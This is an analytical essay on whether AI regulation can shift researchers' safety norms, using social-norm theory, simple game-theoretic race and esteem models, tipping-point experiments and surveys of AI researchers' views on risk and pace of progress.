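# Can Regulation Move AI Researchers to Stronger Safety Norms?

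## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A safety norm is a rule of careful conduct that members of a research community follow because they expect colleagues to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Legislatures do not pass these norms, and people who break them face criticism or a damaged reputation instead of a fine. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has such norms and, increasingly, laws as well. Debate about the laws mostly concerns deterrence, or whether penalties are large enough and likely enough to keep companies from doing something dangerous. Some people who favour regulation argue that it can also strengthen norms. In their view, a government that restricts the training of the largest AI systems shows researchers that it takes the danger seriously, and they will then begin to expect more care of one another.

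Their argument has three premises:

1. The AI research community has a lax norm about safety, and this norm sustains itself.
2. A more careful norm, once in place, would also sustain itself.
3. Government rules can move the community from the lax norm to the careful one.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. If careful conduct cannot sustain itself, it will decay whenever enforcement weakens, and the law alone will have to keep researchers careful for as long as the danger lasts. If careful conduct can sustain itself but rules cannot bring it about, regulation can at most deter people. And if researchers are already careful, there is no lax norm to replace.

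The community includes academics, researchers and engineers at AI companies, and the people who organise conferences and select their papers. These groups look to different colleagues for approval, so conduct that is normal in one may seem odd in another. Researchers also do not always control the conduct at issue. Managers usually decide when a company releases a model, and norms among its engineers affect that decision mainly when engineers object, refuse to take part, or resign.

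A safety norm might require researchers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before its release. It might also require them to report incidents, including those that did no harm, to withhold the details of a method that would chiefly help people with bad intentions, or to refuse to work on a project they judge unsafe. Each of these has a drawback for the researcher, such as lost time, embarrassment, or the loss of a publication or a job.

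### What a social norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds her definition of a social norm out of expectations, which makes it a good fit for this argument. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, she starts with a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. For AI, R might be "test the model for dangerous capabilities", S the weeks before a release, and P the staff of the leading companies. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

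- They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
- They prefer to follow R in S, provided that they hold two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation: enough of P follows R. The other is a normative expectation: enough of P thinks that they ought to follow R. Some people need to believe, in addition, that others may punish or reward them.

Bicchieri calls the people who meet these conditions conditional followers. Actual followers are those who also believe that the proviso holds, and who therefore prefer to act on the rule. So a rule can be a social norm in a community where hardly anyone obeys it. For example, an AI company might employ hundreds of engineers who would run the tests if they thought their peers ran them and cared, but who skip them because they don't think either is true. This is the promising case for regulation, because the engineers' preferences can stay as they are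 and only their beliefs about one another need to change. Each person also has their own threshold for how many colleagues are "enough".

An engineer who always tests models before release may have motives other than a social norm, and an outsider who sees only the tests cannot tell which motive she has. If she tests out of habit, she does so regardless of what her colleagues do, just as people brush their teeth. If she privately believes that releasing an untested model is wrong, she will test even in a company where nobody else does. If she has a legal duty, a statute sets out who must test and when, and the state attaches a formal penalty to failure. She follows a social norm only if she tests because she believes that her peers do so and think she should. To tell whether she is following a social norm, Bicchieri asks what she would do if she learned that the others had stopped.

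The engineer doesn't have to reason through any of this consciously. Bicchieri offers her definition as a rational reconstruction, and she holds that people often follow norms automatically once something in the situation brings the norm to mind. They can also avoid such situations. She cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour later. A company that called its new model a limited preview, and so not a release, would be avoiding a norm of testing in much the same way.

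*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) predicts that when a person's own view of what is right conflicts with what she believes her group thinks is right, she will act on the latter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports some support for this, including a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur in which discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society required of them. That setting is very different from AI research, but if the prediction carries over, persuading individual researchers that AI is dangerous may change little while each still believes that the others are unconcerned.

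Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) count a principle as a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. On their account, a rule that nearly everyone privately rejects is not a norm, however faithfully people obey it. Bicchieri's definition does count such rules as norms. The argument about regulation needs a definition that does, because lax conduct that most researchers privately regret is one thing a government might hope to change.

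### Equilibrium and pluralistic ignorance

A norm that sustains itself is an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which no one gains by being the only one to change. A community may have several equilibria. Bicchieri illustrates the idea with a pair of two-player games, which fit two rival AI teams well. Each team can test its model before release or skip the tests and ship sooner. The table shows how each team ranks the four possible outcomes, with team A's ranking first.

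| What the teams do | Without a norm | With a norm of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | second, second | best, best |
| A tests, B skips | worst, best | worst, third |
| A skips, B tests | best, worst | third, worst |
| Both skip | third, third | second, second |

The middle column is the prisoner's dilemma. Each team does better by skipping whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to skip, which leaves both worse off than if both had tested. In the right-hand column, the norm has changed what the teams want. A team that skips while its rival tests now meets with disapproval, so what was its best outcome is now its third-best. This game has two equilibria. Both teams testing is one, because neither gains by switching to skipping. Both skipping is still the other, since a team that tests alone bears the cost and gets nothing for it. Which one the teams settle into depends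 on what each expects the other to do.

The argument about regulation depends on which column describes AI research. Suppose team A learns that team B has begun to test. This gives A a reason to test as well if the right-hand column applies, but a reason to skip testing and ship first if the middle column does. Bicchieri makes the latter point about a player who discovers that her partner always cooperates. Evidence that others are careful helps only where researchers also believe that others think they ought to be careful. A field in the prisoner's dilemma has no second equilibrium to move to, so a government that wants careful conduct there must first change the payoffs, by imposing penalties or by helping to create the disapproval assumed in the right-hand column.

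Researchers can also be lax about safety because their norms prize something else. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that computer scientists traditionally prized "intellectual merit", the kind of achievement that wins grants and places in top journals, and that many regarded the effects of their work on society as someone else's job. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had called on the field to give up "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for consequences part of how practitioners define what they do. If Baum was right, a researcher who stopped to worry about safety not only lost time but also departed from her colleagues' idea of good work. However, he based this account on reading and dealings with researchers rather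 than a survey, and it is eight years old.

A norm can survive without anyone's approval through pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. When researchers in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords whether they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, every landlord said yes, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri describes how such an error can sustain an unpopular norm. People look to their peers for guidance and see what they do, or at least the results, but fear of ridicule keeps everyone from speaking frankly. Each person knows that she conforms partly because of pressure, but takes other people's conformity as a sign of what they really think. She therefore conforms too, which misleads the next person.

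This could happen in an AI company. Every engineer on a team might prefer to delay a release for another month of tests, but each sees the others working towards the launch date without complaint, concludes that they are content, and says nothing. If lax conduct persists for this reason, correcting the engineers' mistaken belief about each other could change it quickly. That would not work if the engineers really do prefer to ship, because their belief about each other would already be correct.

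### Rules from outside and motives from within

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) is an early statement of the idea that regulation could change researchers' attitudes as well as their incentives. Baum distinguished two ways of getting AI researchers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. Extrinsic measures come from outside the research community, as constraints that require or forbid certain designs or as incentives that make them more or less attractive. These measures generally presuppose that researchers would otherwise choose differently, so they need a way to check compliance and punish failure. Intrinsic measures encourage researchers to want safe designs. Baum's examples include cultivating social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing safe work in appealing ways and stigmatizing harmful work.

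His more important point is that the two interact, because researchers' reaction to a rule can determine whether it works. Baum observed that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But a constitutional ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags to protest the ban.

These examples show that reactions matter, but they don't show whether laws change norms or norms make laws work. A dog-fouling law that works without enforcement may have created a norm, or it may just as well have written down what most owners already thought, in which case the norm explains the law's success. The flag-burning case is a conjecture about a law that does not exist. Baum borrowed from other fields because, as he acknowledged, there was little research on promoting beneficial AI at the time.

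Baum wanted researchers to care about the social effects of their work, but people can follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense without caring about what it protects, because they need only prefer to conform. An engineer who thinks dangerous-capability tests are a waste of time will still run them if she expects her colleagues to run them and to think less of her if she does not. Regulation could therefore change the norm without changing many researchers' minds about the danger.

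Four kinds of rules are at issue, and governments have adopted several of them for AI since 2023. Licensing forbids an activity, such as training a very large model, without prior government permission. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. A disclosure duty requires a developer to report information such as test results and accidents to the authorities or the public. In an audit, an outside examiner checks a developer's models or working practices against a standard. All four are extrinsic in Baum's sense. The open question is whether they also have intrinsic effects, for instance by giving cautious researchers a justification for acting on their caution.

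The general theory of social norms gives some reason to doubt that regulation can strengthen researchers' safety norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that norms are hard to use as instruments because nobody can simply amend them as a legislature amends a statute. But norms sometimes change fast. The same entry notes that smoking in public without asking quickly became unacceptable. Norms and laws can also be used together. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which deals with how to make AI systems serve society as well as their operators, sees much room for better norms among the people who build AI but concludes that norms alone cannot govern complex modern societies. Advocates of regulation may make the strong claim that careful conduct will outlast the repeal of the rule that started it, or the weaker claim that, while the rule stays in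 force, the norm will guide conduct that inspectors cannot see.

### What makes a norm better

A stronger norm counts as better here only if the harm from AI that it prevents outweighs the benefits it delays or causes people to abandon. By that measure, a norm can be too cautious. Researchers who withhold every method with a conceivable misuse also withhold it from the people who would build defences against that misuse. Those who refuse every project with an uncertain outcome leave the work to less scrupulous colleagues. Testing a harmless model for months delays its benefits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study of how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI, raised this concern as a question about how the field could create strong, enforceable norms without preserving rigid or biased ones that hamper diversity and creativity.

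The risk is greater because norms last. Baum saw this as an advantage. He argued that if researchers came to care about the social effects of present-day AI, they would carry the habit over to the more powerful systems of the future. But an equilibrium can persist whether or not it is good, and *The Rules We Live By* warns that harmful norms are difficult to eliminate once established. Pluralistic ignorance can sustain excessive caution as well as carelessness. A safety test that every engineer privately considers useless could survive for years, because each sees the others performing it diligently and assumes they believe in it.

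## Does the field have more than one stable norm?

The case for using rules to change norms assumes that careless and careful conduct are both equilibria in AI research. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether they are. But simple game-theory models show which losses, fears and rewards among researchers would make both equilibria, and laboratory experiments show how groups abandon one norm for another.

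### Two developers and a possible catastrophe

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputed the common assumption that AI developers are in an arms race. She compared three games in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI system or hold back. In every game, a player who builds loses 1. In the arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. In Grace's "suicide race", a system built by either player destroys everything, so both players lose 10, in addition to the 1 that each builder loses. The "safety-or-suicide race" mixes the two. If anyone builds, there is some chance of catastrophe, and if the players survive, the payoffs are those of the arms race. The table shows the expected payoffs, with player A's first, using Grace's 50% chance of catastrophe for the mixed game.

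| What the players do | Arms race | Suicide race | Mixed game, 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A builds, B holds back | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| A holds back, B builds | −10, 9 | −10, −11 | −10, −1 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building in the arms race and by holding back in the suicide race. In the mixed game, A does better by copying B. If B builds, A expects −6 from building and −10 from holding back. If B holds back, A expects −1 from building and 0 from holding back. So the mixed game has two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which neither does.

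Grace did not calculate how much trust the players need, but it follows from her payoffs. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability q. Holding back then gives A an expected payoff of −10(1 − q), and building gives −q − 6(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above 80%. Two players who both prefer mutual restraint will therefore both build if each is only 75% sure that the other will hold back. The 80% is a two-player version of a tipping threshold, which in a larger group is the share of colleagues a person must expect to be careful before being careful is that person's best choice.

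Now suppose a government imposes a fine of t on anyone who builds. A should then hold back if q is above (4 − t)/5. A fine of 1.5 cuts the required confidence from 80% to 50%. A fine of 4 cuts it to zero, so A has no reason to build even if B is certain to. The government could drop the fine, without either player starting to build, once both have held back long enough for each to be more than 80% sure that the other will continue.

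The number of stable norms depends on p, the chance of catastrophe. Mutual restraint is stable only if a player who builds alone expects to lose by it. That player's expected payoff is 9 − 20p, which is negative only when p is above 45%. Mutual building is stable only if a player whose rival builds does better by building too. Building then yields −1 − 10p and holding back yields −10, so p must be below 90%. The game has two equilibria only when p is between 45% and 90%.

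Below a 45% chance of catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, for example, each player expects −2 if both build and 0 if neither does, but a player who builds alone expects 7. A fine above 7 would make restraint stable. If the government lifted the fine, though, each player would again do better by building, however long they had held back and however much they trusted each other. A rule in this range therefore works only while the government enforces it. Above 90%, a rule can do little except inform people. Grace compared this to the way the whole world manages not to eat sand.

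Grace called her parameters, including these payoffs, "made up" and pointed out that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the research costs of building powerful AI. If each player loses L in a catastrophe instead of 10, the lower limit becomes 9/(10 + L). With L at 100, two equilibria exist from a risk of about 8% upwards, and with L at 1,000 from about 1%. A 10% risk with a loss of 100 gives the same 80% threshold as Grace's 50% risk with a loss of 10. Grace cited a median estimate among researchers of 5–10% for the chance that AI destroys humanity, but one can't tell from such estimates alone whether researchers are in a prisoner's dilemma. One would also have to know how they weigh the loss against the prize.

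The upper limit stays at 90% however large L is, because once a rival builds, the catastrophe threatens a player who holds back as much as one who builds. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar result in their working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, summarised by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and they may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal is negative, since they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. However, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. The argument about regulation needs this kind of response, although the model concerns firms' budgets rather than researchers' norms.

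Other assumptions can make care worthwhile even for a player who acts alone. In one of Grace's more detailed models, an unsafe system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of a player's safety work spills over to the rival. The player does best to put everything into safety, even though this leaves no chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning. A researcher in that position who had the right beliefs about the spillover would choose safety without a rule or norm. Grace concluded from such examples that it is far from obvious whether developers are in an arms race. The examples also leave it unclear whether developers are in a game with two equilibria.

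### Esteem among many colleagues

Players in Grace's games hold back because they fear a catastrophe and trust each other. They have the empirical expectations that a social norm requires, but no one disapproves of anyone. But an individual engineer's conduct barely affects the chance of a catastrophe, so if she takes care to her own disadvantage, she probably has other reasons, and one may be what her colleagues think of her. Grace illustrated how strong that motive can be with the example of clothing. Even people who think Victorian clothes are prettier than modern ones do not wear them in the street, because it is not done.

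A small model shows how esteem can create two equilibria. It was invented as an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI researchers. Each researcher in a large group chooses to be careful or careless. Careful researchers lose time and publications, a loss of c. They gain esteem worth s times the share of their colleagues who are careful, assuming that only careful people admire care. Careless researchers have neither the loss nor the esteem. A researcher who expects a share x of her colleagues to be careful should therefore be careful if sx is greater than c, so the tipping threshold is c/s.

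Let c be 3 and s be 5, so the threshold is 60%. If researchers expect half of their colleagues to be careful, being careful would bring them esteem worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 they lose by being careful. So they are careless, see others do the same, and lower their expectations until no one is careful. If they had expected 70% of their colleagues to be careful, the esteem would have been worth 3.5, and their expectations would have risen until everyone was careful. Both outcomes are stable, and the same people with the same values could end up in either.

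Suppose the government now imposes a penalty of 1 on carelessness. A researcher should be careful if 5x − 3 is greater than −1, so the threshold falls to 40%. At an expected share of 50%, care now gives −0.5 and carelessness gives −1. Researchers become careful, notice that others have too, and raise their expectations until the whole field is careful. This small penalty was enough because the expected share was already fairly close to the old threshold. Persuading someone who expected no colleagues to be careful would have taken a penalty of 3.

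If the government then repeals the rule, a careful researcher in a careful field still gets 5 − 3 = 2, while a careless one gets 0, so the norm survives. But suppose esteem is worth only 2.5. A penalty of 2 would still move the field from an expected 50% to full compliance. After repeal, though, a careful researcher would get 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 even if all her colleagues were careful, so she and everyone else would do better to be careless. In general, the norm can survive repeal if s exceeds c and collapses if it does not. An inspector would find everyone careful in both fields while the rule is in force.

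Expectations take time to change, so the government can also repeal the penalty too early. If researchers at first expected 50% of their colleagues to be careful and the penalty was raising that figure, dropping it at 55% would let expectations fall back, while waiting until 65% would let them keep rising without it. The size of the penalty needed also depends on where expectations start. If researchers expect only 30% of their colleagues to be careful, a penalty of 1 leaves them below the new threshold of 40%, so they stay careless and incur the penalty. Changing their behavior would take a penalty above 1.5. The model also assumes that s stays the same under the rule, although colleagues may think less highly of care that the law compels.

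If Baum was right that computer scientists prize intellectual merit over concern for consequences, careless researchers may also earn esteem from one another for fast and brilliant work. Suppose this esteem is worth 5 times the share of colleagues who are careless. The threshold for care then rises from 60% to 80%, and a penalty of 1 lowers it by ten percentage points instead of twenty. Once everyone is careful, the equilibrium is as stable as before, but reaching it is much harder.

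In a real field, some people will be careful whatever happens and some never will be. Suppose 20% are always careful, 20% never are, and the other 60% have the 60% threshold from the example. The field then has two stable states, one with 20% careful and one with 80% careful. If 45% were never careful, at most 55% could be, which is below the threshold, so the better state would disappear. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* treats such differences more fully and also finds either one or two stable levels of participation, depending on how many people are certain to act and how many might be persuaded to. Whether AI research has two stable norms therefore depends on the mix of people in it as well as on the average researcher.

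*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models whether AI researchers follow proposed norms, in order to find out when voluntary codes of AI ethics could work without enforcement. One survey had counted 84 such codes. Each researcher in the model belongs to a group, such as a laboratory or a university department, and gives up a fraction c of her resources if she follows the norm. If too few members follow it, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they have. Both r and m describe the danger as researchers perceive it.

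There is no esteem in this model, so a researcher gains from following the norm only if her contribution makes the difference between success and failure and rm is greater than c. In some simulations, the only stable state was one in which nobody followed the norm. Others had a second stable state, in which some followed it and the rest benefited without contributing. LaCroix and Mohseni found that small groups, low costs and a high perceived risk favoured cooperation. Small groups presumably help because each member is more likely to make the difference. If this finding is right, a norm might take hold in one laboratory and fail in another, and "the field" may be too large to have a norm.

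### How groups tip in the laboratory

These models make assumptions about how people respond to one another. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small minority can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members of a group at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and asked both people to give it a name. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name.

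The researchers then added confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of each group and always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates were less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates were 25% or more, most of the participants adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

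A participant in this game should use whichever name most of her recent partners have used, so her own threshold is about half. The group tips when confederates make up only a quarter of it, because they never give in. A participant who happens to meet several of them in a row switches to the new name, and her next partners then see it from her too. The committed minority needed to tip a group can therefore be much smaller than the share of partners it takes to make each person switch.

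The 25% figure does not carry over directly to AI safety. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be universal, and the names in their game were equally easy to use, whereas careful research takes longer than careless research. In the esteem model with c at 3 and s at 5, a committed quarter of the field would not be enough to make the rest careful, because they need to expect 60% of the field to be careful before they switch. A penalty above 1.75 would lower that threshold below 25%, and the committed quarter could then start a shift to careful research. A field with more researchers who are careful on principle therefore needs a weaker rule.

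Estimates from outside the laboratory of the minority needed to change a norm vary widely. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts that put it at 30–40% for the representation of women in leadership and at 0.3% for some linguistic, political and social changes. This range gives almost no guidance on how many committed researchers it would take to change a norm in AI.

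A change of norm in AI research might also begin because researchers gradually become more worried, rather than because a minority campaigns for it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied that situation in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. In their experimental societies, preferences changed gradually, giving people a growing reason to abandon the old norm, but anyone who abandoned it was penalized for failing to match the others. For 96% of the societies, a threshold model, in which a person's willingness to break with a norm depends on how many others already have, correctly predicted whether the norm would change.

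When participants could choose the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. AI researchers might do something similar if they mocked colleagues for raising concerns that many of them had come to share. The participants who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity. Policies that gave the group a common understanding of the benefits of change also helped it abandon harmful norms. The experiment supports the idea that a field can keep a harmful norm after most of its members have stopped wanting it, and that outside intervention can help them change it.

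*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day study of groups that risked a shared loss unless their members cooperated. Groups under a higher risk developed stronger norms, which eroded less easily when the risk later changed. This mildly supports the claim that a norm could survive the repeal of a rule, although the experiment changed the level of risk rather than a rule.

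Tipping can also fail even when the incentives are strong. In *Group identities make fragile tipping points*, Ehret described an experiment around the 2020 US presidential election in which groups made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats played coordination games. After each group had settled on a norm, the experimenters gave a random half of its members strong financial reasons to make the opposite choice. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, Ehret's account for a wider audience, stresses that the treatments differed only in how the options were labelled. Some groups saw neutral labels and others saw partisan images, which had no effect on the payoffs. The working paper reports that groups with neutral labels were slow to form a norm but quick to move to a new one after the intervention. The partisan images made an extreme difference, making tipping unreliable.

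This matters for AI because safety can become a sign of group membership. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that an attempt to slow AI research through regulation would lead AI researchers to see people who work on safety as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". If thorough testing marked an engineer as a member of a rival group, a penalty for carelessness would make her choose between losing money and seeming disloyal to her own group. The esteem model leaves out this conflict because, in the model, everyone who joins careful colleagues admires them. But party loyalty in an election year is about as strong as group identity gets in a laboratory experiment, and AI researchers may feel nothing comparable about safety tests.

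### When a rule helps a race and when it harms one

So far, we have assumed that careless conduct is the worse equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) allows for the possibility that haste is better for everyone in the race. In its model, teams develop AI over many rounds. They share the market's earnings in each round, and the first to finish wins a large final prize. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip them and move at a higher speed, v, but run a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out their gains. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then loses that round's earnings. Teams tend to imitate those that do better.

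When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, two boundaries for r, the risk of a setback, matter. Two safe teams share the prize equally. Two unsafe teams also share it equally, but they get it v times as fast and keep it only if they avoid a setback. Safe development is better for the teams as a whole if r is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so imitation favours safe teams only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v). If skipping precautions makes teams 50% faster, these boundaries are 33% and 78%.

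Han and colleagues call the range below the lower boundary the innovation zone, the range between the boundaries the dilemma zone, and the range above the upper boundary the compliance zone. In the dilemma zone, teams would be better off if they all acted safely, but they drift towards unsafe conduct, so a rule that restrains them raises their average payoff. In the innovation zone, the same rule lowers their average payoff, because the benefits of speed outweigh the setbacks it causes. In the compliance zone, the rule has no effect, because imitation already leads teams to act safely.

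The paper does not count the equilibria in each zone, but we can work them out from its payoffs. When the final prize outweighs everything else, a team facing an unsafe rival gains almost nothing from being safe, so both teams being unsafe is an equilibrium at nearly any level of risk. Both teams being safe is an equilibrium only if half the prize is worth more than the chance to win all of it, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(2v), or 67% in the example. This threshold divides the dilemma zone in two.

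| Risk of a setback, when haste adds 50% to speed | Better for the teams as a whole | Equilibria | Conduct that imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% (innovation) | Unsafe | Unsafe only | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% (dilemma) | Safe | Unsafe only | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% (dilemma) | Safe | Safe and unsafe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% (compliance) | Safe | Safe and unsafe | Safe |

Over most of the dilemma zone, then, a rule helps only while it is in force. A temporary rule is justified only in the narrow band from 67% to 78%, and perhaps in the compliance zone. Han and colleagues see no need for a rule in the compliance zone because, in their simulations, teams that experiment at random eventually lead the others out of unsafe conduct. But a real field could stay stuck in unsafe conduct for longer than the race lasts.

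More teams make the problem worse. With five teams, the dilemma zone extends from 33% to 94%, because at least one team is more likely to cut corners and win. By the same reasoning, mutual safety is then an equilibrium only above 87%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found that each additional firm leads the others to spend more on speed and less on safety.

The kind of rule matters too. Losing one round's earnings after an inspection hardly deters an unsafe team when the final prize is far larger. Han and colleagues conclude that policy for a short race should control the speed of development. If they are right, requiring a company to get a licence before it trains its next model would do more than a small fine for each missed test.

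The conclusions change when the prize is distant and most of a team's income comes from the rounds along the way. Speed then stops mattering, and the chance of detection becomes important. Many teams begin safely and then copy their rival's last move, which discourages cutting corners because the rival will soon do the same. In the main example, with no inspections, these conditionally safe teams have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk of a setback exceeds 25%. But safety is better for the teams as a whole only when the risk exceeds 50%. Between those figures the teams are too careful by the model's standard, and Han and colleagues recommend that policy encourage risk-taking.

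In the model, "social welfare" means the average payoff of the teams in the race. Adding setbacks that also hurt rival teams left the boundaries unchanged in the short race, but the model does not count harm to the public. If unsafe development endangers people who have no stake in the prize, it can be worse for society even at a risk below 33%, while the teams' own incentives stay the same. Some of the innovation zone would then belong to the dilemma zone. The paper's warning against over-regulation is sound for technologies whose failures mainly hurt their developers, but much weaker for the catastrophes that worry advocates of AI regulation.

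Even so, a government that misjudges the risk can do harm, and it may not know which zone it is in. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed letting teams choose whether to pledge to act safely, and sanctioning those that break the pledge. In their model of a short race, this led to good outcomes in every scenario, whether other teams or an institution imposed the sanctions. Teams that see no benefit in caution need not sign. Connections between teams may also reduce the need for rules. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), the conflict between private and common interest is much milder when some teams have far more connections and influence than others. This arguably describes AI research, where many teams watch a few prominent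 companies, so whether a rule reaches those companies may matter more than whether it reaches everyone.

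## What AI researchers believe, and what they think their colleagues believe

What a law has to do depends on what researchers already want. If most of them want more care and hold back only because they wrongly think their colleagues don't (pluralistic ignorance), a government might change their conduct just by showing them what their colleagues think. Otherwise it will have to change their minds or compel them.

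The esteem model gives a rough estimate of the difference if we change it so that a researcher gains esteem from every colleague who approves of care, including those who are careless themselves. As before, she needs more than 3 units of esteem for care to be worthwhile, and the approval of all her colleagues would give her 5. If she thinks that 40% of them approve, she expects 2 units and stays careless. If she then learns that the true figure is 72%, she expects 3.6 and becomes careful without any penalty. But if the true figure is 34%, she expects only 1.7, and it would take a penalty above 1.3 to make her careful.

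The 40% figure is invented. The other two come from separate questions in a survey of AI researchers, in which 72% wanted more research on AI safety and 34% thought slower AI progress would be best.

### What researchers say they want

The survey is the fourth in a series that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began in 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 with a summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

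Asked what global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a slower rate, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted progress to be "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Since 72% wanted more safety research, many of them must have wanted the current pace or a faster one. A rule that requires tests might therefore match what most researchers want, but a rule that holds back the training of large models would not have had even unspoken majority support in 2024.

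Respondents also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On the general version of the question, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. More respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI's capacity to spread false information, for example through deepfakes (83%), and about the manipulation of public opinion (77%) than about a powerful AI system with badly set goals (46%).

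A survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, published in 2025, seems at first to contradict these results. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A team member who sorted the answers by hand writes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the worries were more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction would suggest.

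Both results can be right. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and still name deepfakes when someone asks what worries her most. The difference matters for norms because people learn what their colleagues think mainly from what those colleagues bring up. If half of a laboratory's researchers take the risk of extinction seriously but only 3% ever mention it first, a newcomer will conclude that hardly anyone takes it seriously. Pluralistic ignorance could arise this way without anyone hiding an opinion. This is a conjecture that combines two surveys with different samples.

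Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and asked more directly what people in the field should do. One of his questions, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, was about whether and how soon to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Respondents chose between never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible, and Field broke the answers down by career. He also found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a view about how one's colleagues should behave, which the AI Impacts questions don't measure. But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned without expecting them to delay a release.

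Many AI researchers have long wanted more safety research. In the first AI Impacts survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 47% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That paper's own survey of machine learning researchers, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, put the figure at 68%. The median respondent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* thought safety research should be prioritised "more", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, again found broad agreement. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come before 2021, and the 72% of December 2024 is only slightly higher than Zhang's figure.

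Researchers' wishes may have changed since then even if their answers have not, because the questions ask about priority relative to the present. Someone who wanted more safety research in 2019 and saw the field double in size might say "about the same" in 2024 if her wishes had not changed. If she still says "more", she now wants a larger effort than she did before.

The word "safety" is also broad. Zhang and colleagues told their respondents that it meant making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who wants her product to crash less often could agree with that. Most respondents also thought that machine learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it. Of these results, this comes closest to support for a specific safety norm, since such a review would delay researchers' own papers.

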